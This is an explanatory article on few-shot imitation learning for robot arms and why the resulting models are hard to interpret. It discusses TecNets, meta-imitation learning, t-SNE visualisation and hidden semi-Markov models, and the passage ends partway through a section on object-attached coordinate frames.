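# Few-shot learning for adaptable agents, and why the resulting models are hard to interpret

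## What fast adaptation and interpretability mean

Few-shot learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a new task from a handful of examples; one-shot learning uses a single example. In robotics, it usually means that a person shows a robot a task a few times, and the robot then does it without reprogramming or long training. Interpretability is, roughly, how well people can understand how a system arrives at its behaviour. Many roboticists want robots that are both interpretable and able to learn this way, but it is not clear that this is possible.

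A kitchen worker has a robot arm that puts apples in a red bowl, but today the apples should go in a blue one. If a neural network controls the arm, the usual remedy is to record many new examples and retrain the network, which *From explanation to synthesis* (Burke, Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2019) calls "particularly time consuming". The worker could explain the same change to a colleague by pointing, and the bowl may change again tomorrow.

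The arm, together with its camera and control software, is an *agent*: a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a learned function, by which it chooses an action from what it observes. A *demonstration* is a recording of someone doing the task, with or without the actions that went along with the images. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, survey the many ways of getting from demonstrations to a policy. The plainest is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. Given a set $D$ of recorded pairs of observation $o$ and action $a$, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

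$$\sum_{(o,a)\in D} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o),\,a\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\ell$ measures how far its predicted action falls from the recorded one.

Behavioural cloning can work with a tiny network, but it tends to need a lot of data. Osa and colleagues describe how ALVINN, a 1988 driving system with one hidden layer of five units, steered a vehicle across North America. *A Versatile Agent for Fast Learning from Human Instructors* (2022) describes a test in which an agent had to find and open three doors in a fixed order, with the doors and the starting point placed at random. Behavioural cloning failed with five demonstrations, while FIRL, the paper's own learner, reached a 94% success rate after training on one. If the worker had cloned a policy from two recordings of the blue bowl, the arm would probably have learned just two movements and missed the bowl as soon as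 someone nudged it.

*Meta-learning* moves the expensive part earlier: engineers train the agent on many tasks so that a new one needs only a few examples. For the arm, the earlier tasks might be apples into the red bowl, spoons into a drawer and cups onto a tray. Each task $T$ supplies a *support set* $S_T$, the examples that specify the task, and a *query set* $Q_T$, separate examples of the same task on which the engineers score the result. Training then solves

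$$\min_\theta \sum_T \mathcal{L}\big(A(\theta, S_T),\, Q_T\big),$$

where $A$ is whatever procedure turns the weights and the support set into a working policy, and $\mathcal{L}$ is its error on the query set. This favours weights that adapt well over weights that already do any one task well. On the day itself, the worker's two recordings of the blue bowl are the support set and every later apple is a query.

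*Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (Netanyahu et al., 2024) points out that pretraining on a family of tasks assumes that new tasks resemble the ones in the family. A robot arm that has only put things into containers may not learn to wipe a table from two demonstrations.

### Where the examples end up

To find out what the agent learned, a person would have to inspect whatever $A$ leaves behind in the agent, which differs a good deal between designs.

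One option is to represent the new task as a vector. A network computes a *task embedding* $z$ from the demonstrations and feeds it to a policy whose weights stay fixed, so the action is $\pi_\theta(o, z)$. After the two recordings, the only new thing in the robot is $z$, a short list of numbers. Task-Embedded Control Networks (James et al., 2018) work this way.

Another option is to change the weights by *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on the new examples. In the simplest case, this takes one step $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta, S)$, where $\alpha$ sets the step size. Afterwards, many weights have changed slightly, and no single weight stands for "blue".

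The demonstrations can also stay in the model's input, next to the current camera image. In this approach, called *in-context learning*, the action is $\pi_\theta(o, S)$, the weights do not change, and the arm goes back to its old behaviour if someone removes the demonstrations. This is similar to using a task embedding, which also leaves the weights unchanged. The main difference is that a task embedding requires the network to compress the demonstrations into one vector before it acts.

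Robot builders now use all of these with *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take images and an instruction and output robot actions. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) surveys the options and notes that limited input length constrains in-context methods. Its own method, Robotic Steering, combines the categories by using a few demonstrations to find the attention heads (components that move information between parts of the input) that matter for the task, then fine-tuning only those.

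Another approach is to fit a new, small, explicit model to the examples instead of adapting a large network. *Generalizing Robot Imitation Learning with Invariant Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (Tanwani et al., 2018) does this with a statistical model whose states are Gaussians. Burke and colleagues used a chain of simple controllers, each with a goal position for the joints and a gain that sets how hard the arm drives towards it. Their robot had to inspect four coloured blocks in order and reverse direction when it reached a rubber duck. From one demonstration, the method recovered five controllers and a program, with loops and a conditional, that ran them in the right order. An alternative built from linear motion models needed 15 pieces to describe the same movements. Describing this as learning from one demonstration slightly understates the training involved, since Burke and colleagues also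 trained a neural network on 1,700 pairs of images and velocities to guide the search for goals.

Researchers still use this explicit route. In *Teach and Grow* (2026), an AI agent cuts a few demonstrations into segments wherever the state of the task changes, lines the segments up by what they accomplish, and keeps the roles, relations and order they share. It works out the grasp and the path anew for each scene. The agent in *Encore* (2026) writes programs. In one set of tests, it received two packs of demonstrations, neither of which showed the goal, and had to work out from the instruction which part of each to reuse. Its first program succeeded in 18 of 30 cases, compared with one of 30 without demonstrations. In one of the failures, the agent with demonstrations was asked to put a plate on a cabinet. It recorded that no grasp it could hold would reach the cabinet, stopped, and scored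 0 out of 50. Anyone could read that reason, but it was false. The agent without demonstrations kept searching, found such a grasp and scored 50 out of 50.

### Readable parts, or an explanation afterwards

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticizes papers for calling models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguishes two senses of it. An *interpretable model* (Lipton's "transparency") has parts that a person can read and use to predict what the model will do. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training.

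Lipton further divides transparency by whether a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, understand each part by itself, or know that training will converge on a unique answer. A model can meet some of these criteria and not others. For example, a program that reads "grasp apple, move to blue bowl, open gripper" easily meets the first two, but it may have come from a search that nobody can prove will converge on a unique answer. Post-hoc methods include written rationales, lists of similar training examples, and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that would most alter the output if changed.

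Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes, which is likely to perpetuate bad practices. A robot arm sorting apples is hardly a high-stakes case, but the same arm working next to someone's hands might be.

The main weakness of post-hoc explanations is that they can be plausible but wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model plays a game and a second generates verbal explanations of its moves from its internal state. The second model was trained on human players' explanations, so its output can sound right but have little to do with why the first model moved. Saliency maps have a related weakness, since changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. A robot arm's caption could read "placing the apple in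 the blue bowl" when the arm was actually heading for whatever was on the left.

Some after-the-fact methods are more reliable. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some property, such as the colour of the target bowl, from another model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the policy may not use it. In an *intervention*, a researcher deliberately changes the input or the internal activity and observes how the output changes. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) says interventions can separate causes from correlations, and adds that the effect of disturbing one neuron can depend on which others are disturbed with it.

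A blunter objection to interpretable models is that they may not perform well enough. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues, against Rudin, that many interesting problems can't be solved with such models. *Stop comparing spells* illustrates the dilemma with a hypothetical hospital that must decide whether to refuse, on principle, an opaque model that catches 85% of imminent cardiac arrests when a readable one catches 75%. Part of the article's reply is that such gaps often arise because too little effort went into the readable model. That may be true in medicine, where the inputs are things like heart rate and temperature, but it seems less convincing for a robot arm with a camera, because nobody has a short list of rules for finding a bowl in raw pixels. Burke and colleagues use trained networks for perception, so a person can read the plan but not the perception it depends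 on.

Size can also make a model hard to interpret. Lipton notes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and *No silver bullet* argues that the explanations people read off such models by hand can be full of irrelevant conditions. In *Semi-supervised Learning From Demonstration Through Program Synthesis*, Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020) extracted a program from an operator's tour of a simulated oil rig. That program is about a dozen lines long, so neither concern applies much to it.

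### Four questions for the bowl robot

After showing the arm the blue bowl twice, the worker (or an engineer) might ask what task the agent inferred, what changed inside it, which features drive its actions, and whether a person can correct it without new examples.

If the blue bowl was on the left both times, "the blue bowl" and "the left-hand bowl" fit the recordings equally well. A useful description of the inferred task specifies which one applies, so that we can predict where the next apple will go after the bowls swap places. *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications* (Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2020) observes that people who demonstrate a movement rarely mean that one trajectory alone. They mean any trajectory that shares certain features with it, but the recording does not mark which features. It may also contain motions that nobody should copy, such as a detour around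 a cup that is no longer there.

How we can explain what changed inside a model depends on where the method stores information from the examples. If it stores it in a program, someone can point to the line where "red" became "blue". If it uses a task embedding, we can say that the vector moved from one place to another, but that is of no use until somebody works out what the directions mean. Fine-tuning leaves a long list of small differences in the weights. In-context learning changes nothing lasting, so we have to examine the network's activity while the demonstrations are in its input.

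The worker can find out which features drive an action by recolouring or swapping the bowls and watching the arm. Angelov and colleagues did a more systematic version of this for a robot that moves objects across a table. They trained a model to judge whether a given type of user would accept a path, then added objects to the scene and checked whether the boundary of acceptable paths shifted. They ran these tests on the model because repeating them with people was impractical, so the results are only as accurate about users as the model is.

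Ordinary imitation learning does worst at correction. Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2020) write in *Learning from Demonstration with Weakly Supervised Disentanglement* that the usual methods need new demonstrations when the demonstrator changes the task. Their model ties individual axes of its internal vector to words such as "soft" and "hard", so an operator can ask for a softer press by name. The equivalent for the bowl robot would be a colour setting, or a program in which the worker changes "blue" to "green". Writing about proposed European rules on automated decisions, Lipton similarly argued that useful explanations in general should give people a way to contest a decision and have it changed. He found little published work on this in 2016.

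### The complaint in two parts

People who say that few-shot models lack interpretability are usually making two claims at once. One is that nobody can read the representation the model has learned. Burke and colleagues come close to this when they write that end-to-end approaches, in which one network maps images to actions, "typically lack interpretability"; the work they refer to includes one-shot learning from human video. Smith and Ramamoorthy write that a robot trained by deep learning may be "inscrutable to the typical operator", which defeats the purpose of making it easy to reconfigure. Both criticisms apply to deep learning from demonstration in general, regardless of the number of examples.

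Few-shot learning can work with an interpretable model. In *Interpretable Few-Shot Learning via Linear Distillation*, Asadulaev, Kuznetsov and Filchenkov (2019) classified handwritten digits using one linear function per digit and no earlier training on other tasks. With ten examples of each digit, their best variant classified 80.1% correctly, compared with 74.9% for an ordinary neural network. With one example of each, the neural network was slightly ahead, at 44.8% to 43.6%. However, classifying small grey images of digits is very different from acting in a kitchen. Asadulaev and colleagues also demonstrated their model's interpretability with LIME, a post-hoc method that perturbs the input and measures how the predictions change, which is a little awkward for a model meant to be interpretable in itself.

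The other claim is that a few examples don't settle which task is intended, whether the learner is a person or a neural network. A new colleague who watched the worker use the blue bowl twice, on the left both times, would be just as unsure whether the color or the position mattered.

An ambiguous task and a hard-to-read network are separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. Ten thousand demonstrations with the bowls in every arrangement would settle which task the worker meant, but the network would be as hard to read as before. A program that reads "move 40 cm to the left, open gripper" is easy to understand, so the worker can see in advance that it will drop the apple on the table if someone moves the bowl, but it will still make that mistake.

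## Task-Embedded Control Networks, which turn a demonstration into a vector

Task-Embedded Control Networks, or TecNets, store each new task as a vector called a task embedding. *Task-Embedded Control Networks for Few-Shot Imitation Learning* (James, Bloesch and Davison, 2018) calls this vector a *sentence*, although it contains no words. In a TecNet, an embedding network computes the sentence, and a control network uses it to move a robot arm.

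### From two frames to twenty numbers

The embedding network takes the first and last camera frames of each demonstration, combined into one image with six colour channels instead of three. James and colleagues found that they could discard all the frames in between. The network outputs a vector of 20 numbers, scaled to length one.

The sentence can therefore reflect where things started and ended, but not the route between them. This is probably enough for putting apples in bowls. If the worker had steered the apple around a glass of water, the two frames would not show the detour.

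When there are several demonstrations, the sentence is their average. For a task $j$ with demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K$ and an embedding network $f_\theta$, it is

$$s^j = \frac{\bar v}{\lVert \bar v\rVert}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_\theta(\tau_k).$$

Suppose sentences had two numbers instead of 20, and the worker's recordings gave (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.9, 0.3), which has a length of about 0.95. Rescaling it to length one gives about (0.95, 0.32).

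Rescaling the average vector discards its original length, which measures how well the demonstrations agree. The average of two identical unit vectors has length 1, while the average of two perpendicular ones has length about 0.71. An engineer could log the length before rescaling and treat a low value as a rough warning that the worker's two recordings looked like different tasks. The length is always 1 for a single demonstration, so this check needs at least two.

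The control network receives the sentence together with the current camera image and the arm's joint angles. The sentence is *tiled* onto the image, so every pixel carries all 20 numbers alongside its red, green and blue values. This increases the channels of a 125 by 125 pixel image from three to 23. Each filter in the first layer processes a patch of the scene together with the sentence, so it can learn to respond where they match. James and colleagues also tried adding the sentence halfway through a different network, which worked just as well.

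From then on, the robot repeatedly takes a picture, computes an action from the picture and the sentence, and moves. The sentence stays the same until someone gives the robot a new task.

One practical advantage of TecNets is that they need less storage than meta-imitation learning, the rival method at the time, from *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2017). Meta-imitation learning adapts the network's weights to each demonstration, so James and colleagues point out that remembering many tasks requires a separate copy of the weights for each one. A TecNet needs only 20 more numbers per task.

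### How training shapes the sentence

Training uses two kinds of loss, one for the sentences and one for the actions. In each round, James and colleagues drew a batch of 64 tasks and split the examples of each into a support set and a query set. The support sets gave the sentences. The embedding loss then compares each query example's vector $q$ with the sentence of its own task, $s^j$, and with the sentence $s^i$ of every other task in the batch:

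$$\mathcal{L}_{emb} = \sum_{q}\sum_{i\neq j}\max\big[0,\; m - q\cdot s^j + q\cdot s^i\big].$$

Because all the vectors have length one, the dot product $q\cdot s$ is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The margin $m$ was 0.1, though values from 0.01 to 1 also worked. The loss is a *hinge* loss, so it falls to zero once the example is closer to its own sentence than to the other by at least the margin.

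For example, let the task's own sentence be (1, 0) and another task's sentence be (0.6, 0.8). A query example at (0.8, 0.6) has a dot product of 0.8 with its own sentence and 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 with the other, so it is closer to the wrong task. The loss is 0.1 − 0.8 + 0.96 = 0.26, and training will adjust the network to reduce it. A query at (0.96, 0.28) has dot products of 0.96 and 0.8. The sum is 0.1 − 0.96 + 0.8 = −0.06, and the hinge sets this to zero, so this pair does not change the network.

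This loss only distinguishes between "same task" and "different task". It separates a red bowl, a pink bowl and a saucepan in the same way, with no term that rewards putting the red bowl nearer to the pink bowl than to the saucepan. James and colleagues wanted visually similar tasks to end up close together, and they report that this happened. If so, it is presumably because similar images tend to produce similar outputs in this kind of network, not because of the loss.

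The control loss, $\mathcal{L}_{ctr}$, is ordinary behavioural cloning with squared error, except that the policy also receives the sentence. James and colleagues computed it on the query examples ($Q$) and also on the support examples ($U$), which are easier because the sentence came from them. The complete loss is a weighted sum over tasks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Tec} = \sum_{\mathcal{T}} \lambda_{emb}\mathcal{L}_{emb} + \lambda^{U}_{ctr}\mathcal{L}^{U}_{ctr} + \lambda^{Q}_{ctr}\mathcal{L}^{Q}_{ctr},$$

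with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. Both networks train on it together. If the arm reaches for the wrong bowl, the error changes the control network and also flows back through the sentence to the embedding network. The sentence is therefore a private code between two networks, which they develop because it helps the arm move correctly.

The choice of training tasks also limits what a sentence can mean. In these experiments, the objects moved around between examples of the same task, so a task was always "this object" and never "whatever is on the left". Given two recordings of a blue bowl on the left, such a network would probably reach for the blue bowl, which is what our worker wants. A worker who meant the left-hand bowl could not convey this to the network.

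### Reaching, pushing and placing

James and colleagues tested TecNets on a real robot arm and on two simulated problems from Finn and colleagues. In the reaching problem, a simulated two-jointed arm has to touch a target of a certain colour and ignore two targets of other colours. In the pushing problem, a seven-jointed arm has to push one of two objects onto a red spot. The objects include chess pieces and model animals, and the test uses objects that are new to the robot.

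The success rates, in percent, were:

| Method | Reaching, one demonstration | Pushing, one demonstration | Pushing, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TecNets | 86.31 | 77.25 | 80.86 |
| TecNets without the control loss on support examples | 25.68 | 70.72 | 72.07 |
| TecNets without the embedding loss | 10.48 | 58.56 | 67.12 |
| Zeros in place of the sentence | 20.30 | 2.49 | – |
| A demonstration image in place of the sentence | 19.17 | 37.61 | – |
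| Meta-imitation learning, images only | 29.36 | 66.44 | 70.50 |
| Meta-imitation learning, images, arm state and actions | 93.00 | 85.81 | 88.75 |

TecNets beat meta-imitation learning when both had only images of the demonstration. When meta-imitation learning also had the recorded actions and the state of the arm, it did better than TecNets in every column of the results table. The relevant comparison depends on how people will teach the robot, since moving the arm by remote control produces a record of actions but filming the task does not.

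The large gap in reaching rests on a weaker comparison than the gap in pushing. An arm that picks one of the three targets at random will succeed 33% of the time, so meta-imitation learning's 29.36% suggests that it learned nothing about which colour to reach for. Finn and colleagues had not published an images-only result for reaching. James and colleagues got this one by running the published code themselves, and they may not have found the best settings for it. The pushing result for meta-imitation learning comes from Finn and colleagues. The pushing test had 444 trials. TecNets succeeded in 343 of them (77.25%) and meta-imitation learning in 295 (66.44%).

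TecNets also did well at pushing when they received only two images of a demonstration, which is some evidence against a guess by Finn and colleagues. They thought their baseline, which received only the last image, performed poorly because the full movement reveals the object's mass and friction.

James and colleagues trained the real robot's control network entirely in simulation, on 1,000 tasks with 12 examples each. The job was to drop an object the arm was already holding into one of three containers. They used *domain randomisation*, varying the simulated lighting, textures, object sizes and camera position so widely that a real kitchen looks like one more variation. A person then demonstrated each new task once by steering the real arm with a virtual-reality controller.

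The robot succeeded in 72.97% of trials, well above the one-third expected from choosing containers at random. James and colleagues report 72 trials, from 18 tasks with four examples each, but no whole number of successes in 72 gives that percentage. The figure matches 54 successes in 74 trials, so there may have been two extra trials or a small arithmetic error. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the margin of error with so few trials is about ten percentage points either way.

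On a similar task with a different robot, meta-imitation learning reached 90% with the full demonstration and 68.33% with video only. Finn and colleagues trained it on about 1,300 real demonstrations, so we can't tell from these numbers which method is better. TecNets used no real training data, which is more impressive given this comparison.

### What an engineer can inspect

A TecNet's 20 numbers can be inspected, but no single number has a stated meaning, and there is a mathematical reason not to expect one. We could apply the same rotation to every sentence in its 20-dimensional space and adjust the control network's first layer to undo it. All 20 numbers would change, but every dot product and every action would stay the same, so both versions would have the same training loss. "Blue" might still correspond to some direction in the space, which a probe could look for, but there is no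 reason for that direction to match any one of the 20 numbers.

Distances between sentences are more informative, because the rotation doesn't change them. An engineer could take the dot product of the worker's sentence with the stored sentence for the red bowl. If it were 0.99, the embedding network would barely have distinguished the two tasks, and the worker should expect the robot to confuse them. A low value would show that the network separates the tasks, but not whether it does so by colour, shape or something else in the picture.

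In their ablations, James and colleagues removed one part at a time to help establish which parts are necessary. Without the embedding loss, success in reaching fell to 10.48%. A robot that reached competently for a random target would succeed three times as often, so the arm must have been failing to reach anything much of the time. The drop therefore doesn't show that the embedding loss puts the colour into the sentence. In pushing, success without the embedding loss was still 58.56%, so the control loss can produce a usable sentence by itself on some problems.

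The result of replacing the sentence with zeros is similarly hard to interpret. If this only removed information about which object to push, the robot should still be right about half the time, because there are only two objects. It succeeded in 2.49% of trials, so removing the sentence apparently disrupted the pushing as well as the choice of object. The control network therefore depends heavily on the sentence, but we still don't know which features of the bowl the network gets from it.

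James and colleagues also plotted sentences from the real robot. They recorded five demonstrations of each of 164 tasks, then made one map of all 820 demonstrations and another of the 164 averaged sentences. Each point is shown as the final frame of a demonstration, so a reader can see which containers are close together on the map. Demonstrations of the same task mostly cluster together, with similar-looking tasks nearby, even though the network was trained without any real images.

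The maps use *t-SNE*, a method for giving each data point a location in two or three dimensions, which *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2023) describes in a reworked edition of the original article. Twenty dimensions do not fit on a page, so t-SNE tries to preserve who is next to whom. It begins by turning the distances from each point $s_i$ into probabilities that are large only for close neighbours:

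$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert s_i - s_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The width $\sigma_i$ depends on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. Averaging the two directions, and dividing by the number of points, gives one value $p_{ij}$ per pair. For locations $y_i$ on the page, t-SNE computes a similar quantity,

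$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}},$$

and then shifts the points around to reduce $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. This sum grows quickly when close neighbours land far apart, and much less when strangers land close together. The effect is like a physical system in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel.

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* calls the resulting pictures "tempting to misread". *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains that the method keeps neighbours together regardless of how far apart they originally were. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) adds that the sizes and relative positions of clusters need not match those in the original space. If the map has cups in one corner and bowls in the opposite one, we can't conclude that the network represents them very differently.

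Even the clusters in a t-SNE plot can be misleading. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites experiments in which t-SNE did not faithfully represent clear clusters in real data. However, *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) mentions proofs that t-SNE recovers clusters when the data separate well enough. The sentences may well meet that condition, since the embedding loss trains them to separate. A more direct check, which James and colleagues mention but didn't do, is to match each demonstration to its nearest task sentence in the full 20 dimensions and count how often the match is correct.

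Even a perfect map would not reveal which feature the policy uses. Each real container has its own colour, shape and size, so these features vary together. Five demonstrations with the blue bowl will form an equally tight group whether the network responds to the bowl's colour or its rim. The thumbnails make this worse, because a person who sees five blue bowls in a cluster will naturally assume that colour explains the grouping. The map also leaves out the control network, which may ignore some of the differences between sentences.

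Finding out whether the arm relies on colour or shape requires a test that varies them separately. The worker could demonstrate the task with the blue bowl, then offer the arm a blue plate and a red bowl of the same shape as the original. If the arm went to the plate, colour would be the more likely explanation. James and colleagues reported no such test.

An independent experiment suggests that the vector can lose information about colour. Groth, Hung and colleagues (2020), in *Goal-Conditioned End-to-End Visuomotor Control for Versatile Skill Primitives*, trained a TecNet as a baseline for their own method. A simulated arm had to move either a red or a yellow cube onto either a blue or a green pad, so the vector needed to encode only two choices. Over 1,000 trials per skill, the TecNet succeeded 15.7% of the time when it had to push the right cube onto the right pad, and 0.8% of the time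 when it had to pick the cube up and place it there. The best versions of their method reached 89.3% and 61.4%.

Groth and colleagues noticed that the TecNet often approached the wrong cube. They think the sentence carries less information when tasks differ only in the colour of a small object, so the network infers the wrong task. In the pushing trials it touched the right cube 54.10% of the time, close to chance for two cubes. This is consistent with their explanation, but they inferred it from the robot's behaviour. Comparing the sentences for the red and yellow cubes would have tested it directly. They also note that TecNets were originally designed for reaching and pushing, so the near-total failure at picking up objects may have other causes.

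### Whether the sentence could have warned about cups and plates

When James and colleagues tested their method on a real robot, most of the failures involved cups or plates. They suspect this was because the only containers in the training set were 178 simulated bowls. Someone teaching the robot to use a cup would want to know beforehand that its training included no cups.

The robot might have used the sentence to detect an unfamiliar task. James and colleagues suggest in their introduction that the embedding could indicate how similar a new task is to earlier ones. To check this, the robot would store the 1,000 training sentences, take the dot product of each with the new one, and ask for help if even the best match was poor. This would take a fraction of a second and need no extra training.

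There are two reasons to doubt that it would work. First, every sentence has length one, so the network can't indicate uncertainty about an unfamiliar object, such as a plate, by producing a shorter vector. Second, the embedding loss never required the network to separate plates from bowls, so the plate's vector could easily be close to that of a wide, shallow bowl. The best match would then score close to 1, and the robot would continue without warning.

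The other reason is that the sentence may not have been the problem. Suppose the embedding network correctly picks out the cup, but the control network has only learned to drop things into wide openings. The arm would head for the right container and miss. Checking the sentence would not reveal this mistake, because it happens in the control network. The t-SNE maps offer some support for this explanation. If the 164 tasks included cups and plates, as the robot's test objects did, then the embedding network was grouping real cups sensibly. To tell which network failed, we would need to know how often the arm went to the wrong container and how often it missed the right one, but James and colleagues do not report these failures separately.

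It would be fairly easy to test this by calculating the best match for each of the 18 test tasks and seeing whether the tasks with poor matches failed more often. With only about 20 failures, the answer would be rough. I would expect such a check to detect when a robot is suddenly asked to wipe a table more reliably than when it is handed a cup.

### Human demonstrations and later designs

A year later, in *Learning One-Shot Imitation from Humans without Humans*, Bonardi, James and Davison (2019) extended TecNets so that a person could demonstrate a task with their own hand. They built a simulated human arm with 26 joints and covered it in random textures, so that a real arm would look like another variation. Each training task had 15 demonstrations by the simulated human arm and 15 by the simulated robot.

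The sentence now came only from the human demonstrations, and the control network had to produce the robot's actions from it. The embedding loss compared human examples only with each other. Bonardi and colleagues did not explicitly train the embeddings of human and robot examples of the same task to be similar, because training both networks jointly turned out to be enough.

With one demonstration by a real person, the robot placed objects correctly in 88.9% of trials and pushed them correctly in 84.7%. An earlier system trained on thousands of real demonstrations scored 93.8% and 88.9%. The robot still placed objects correctly in 87.5% of trials when a tablecloth was removed between the demonstration and its attempt. When Bonardi and colleagues left the simulated arm out of training and let the object float to its container, the success rate for real-world placing fell to 39%, and the robot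 seemed to choose a container at random. The sentence was evidently sensitive to whether an arm was in the picture, and nobody could have learned this by looking at its 20 numbers.

Bonardi and colleagues trained on 105 varied shapes instead of only bowls, and tested on bowls, plates, cups and pots. The placing score rose from 72.97% to 88.9%, as we would expect if the all-bowl training set had caused the problems with cups and plates. However, they also used more than twice as many tasks and different loss weights, so the varied shapes may not account for all of the improvement.

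*Plan Arithmetic* (Devin, Geng and colleagues, 2019) kept the first and last frames and a similar loss for pairs of demonstrations, but dropped the fixed, unit-length task vector. Its policy receives the vector for the whole task minus the vector for what the robot has done so far. Suppose the task is to take a red cube out of a box and put a yellow one in. Once the red cube is out, the difference should represent only the yellow part. An extra loss trains the vectors for two halves of a demonstration to add up to the vector for the whole.

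Adding task vectors makes some corrections possible without a new demonstration. In a simple simulated world of tools and materials, Devin and colleagues added the vectors of two one-skill tasks, and the agent completed both in 76% of trials, compared with 59% for their version of TecNets. On tasks with eight skills, twice as many as in training, its success rate was 40%, compared with 17% for TecNets. For the kitchen arm, the worker could add the vectors for "apple in the blue bowl" and "spoon in the drawer" to have it do both. The individual numbers in the vectors are still just as hard to interpret. Addition also ignores order, so the sum cannot specify which job comes first, and the agent can tell only if the situation makes it obvious.

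Task embeddings are now one option among many. *See Once, Then Act* (2025) lists them alongside meta-learning, predicted sub-goals and transformer networks, and its own system predicts a sequence of internal action codes from a video before it predicts the robot's movements. In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also kept the weights frozen and used one human video per new task, with an average success rate of 62%. Their robot repeatedly estimates how far through the demonstrated task it is, instead of summarising the video once. It then predicts what its own cameras should show next and works out the action from that prediction. An engineer can compare the estimated progress with what the arm is visibly doing, whereas a TecNet's sentence stays the same throughout the task.

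## A hidden semi-Markov model that learns from four demonstrations

*Generalizing Robot Imitation Learning with Invariant Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (Tanwani et al., 2018) describes a robot that learned a pick-and-place task from four demonstrations, with no earlier training on other tasks. Tanwani and colleagues fitted the recordings with a statistical model made up of averages, spreads and probabilities. These refer to real places and times, unlike the 20 numbers in a TecNet's sentence, so the model should be easier to interpret than most few-shot models.

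### Phases of a movement

A robot arm puts an apple in a bowl in four phases: it reaches, grasps, carries and lets go. A recording of the movement contains only numbers, such as the gripper's position and speed, and doesn't mark where one phase ends and the next begins. A *hidden Markov model* treats the phase as a hidden state that generates the recorded numbers. Each state has a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose mean is the arm's typical position in that phase and whose variance measures how far the arm strays from it. With more than one number per moment, the variance becomes a *covariance matrix*, which also records which numbers rise and fall together.

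The model also has a table of *transition probabilities* $a_{i,j}$, each the chance that state $j$ comes after state $i$. If the worker always grasps after reaching, the entry for going from reaching to grasping is close to 1. If the worker carries half the apples to the left of the kettle and half to the right, the table can give each route a probability of 0.5.

Ordinary hidden Markov models are bad at modeling how long each state lasts. At each step, the model stays in its current state with a fixed probability $p$, so a stay of exactly $s$ steps has probability $p^{s-1}(1-p)$, which is always largest for $s=1$. With $p = 0.9$, the average stay is ten steps but the most likely stay is one step, which is a poor description of an arm carrying an apple, a movement that takes many steps. A hidden *semi*-Markov model gives each state its own distribution of durations. Tanwani and colleagues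 used a Gaussian for this too, so a phase might last 30 steps, give or take five.

To fit the model, they first sorted the recorded points into rough clusters and then alternated between two calculations. The first finds $\gamma_{t,i}$, the probability that point $t$ belongs to state $i$ given the whole recording. The second recomputes each state's mean as a weighted average of the points $\xi_t$,

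$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_t \gamma_{t,i}\,\xi_t}{\sum_t \gamma_{t,i}},$$

and updates the covariances and transition probabilities in a similar way. They stopped when the fit barely improved, then estimated the durations from the most likely sequence of states.

When the robot has to act, the model predicts which state it should be in at each future step:

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \sum_{s}\sum_{j}\alpha_{t-s,\,j}\;a_{j,i}\;\mathcal{N}(s\mid\mu_i^S,\Sigma_i^S).$$

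For state $i$ to finish at time $t$, it must have lasted some number of steps $s$ and followed some state $j$. The formula adds up the probabilities for every combination of $s$ and $j$, where $\mathcal{N}(s\mid\mu_i^S,\Sigma_i^S)$ is the probability that state $i$ lasts $s$ steps. The robot takes the state with the highest $\alpha$ at each step.

The result looks like a staircase, with 30 steps at the mean of "reach" followed by a sudden jump to the mean of "grasp". An arm can't jump, so a *linear quadratic tracking controller* smooths the path. It chooses the commands $u_t$ that minimise

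$$\sum_t (\xi_t-\hat\mu_t)^\top Q_t(\xi_t-\hat\mu_t) + u_t^\top R_t u_t,$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ is the current stair, $Q_t$ sets the penalty for being away from it and $R_t$ sets the penalty for effort. This problem has an exact solution that behaves much like a spring and a damper pulling the arm towards the path. Tanwani and colleagues write that the strength of the pull reflects the precision the task requires, so the arm should be stiff where the demonstrations agreed and softer where they differed. An engineer can print these stiffness values and see how strongly the arm will resist a nudge in each phase.

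### What happens when an object moves

So far, the model only knows about fixed positions, and it would put the apple where the bowl used to be. To deal with this, Tanwani and colleagues describe each demonstration from several *frames*, which are coordinate systems attached to objects. A frame with origin $b_j$ and orientation $A_j$ turns a recorded point into

$$\xi_t^{(j)} = A_j^{-1}(\xi_t - b_j).$$

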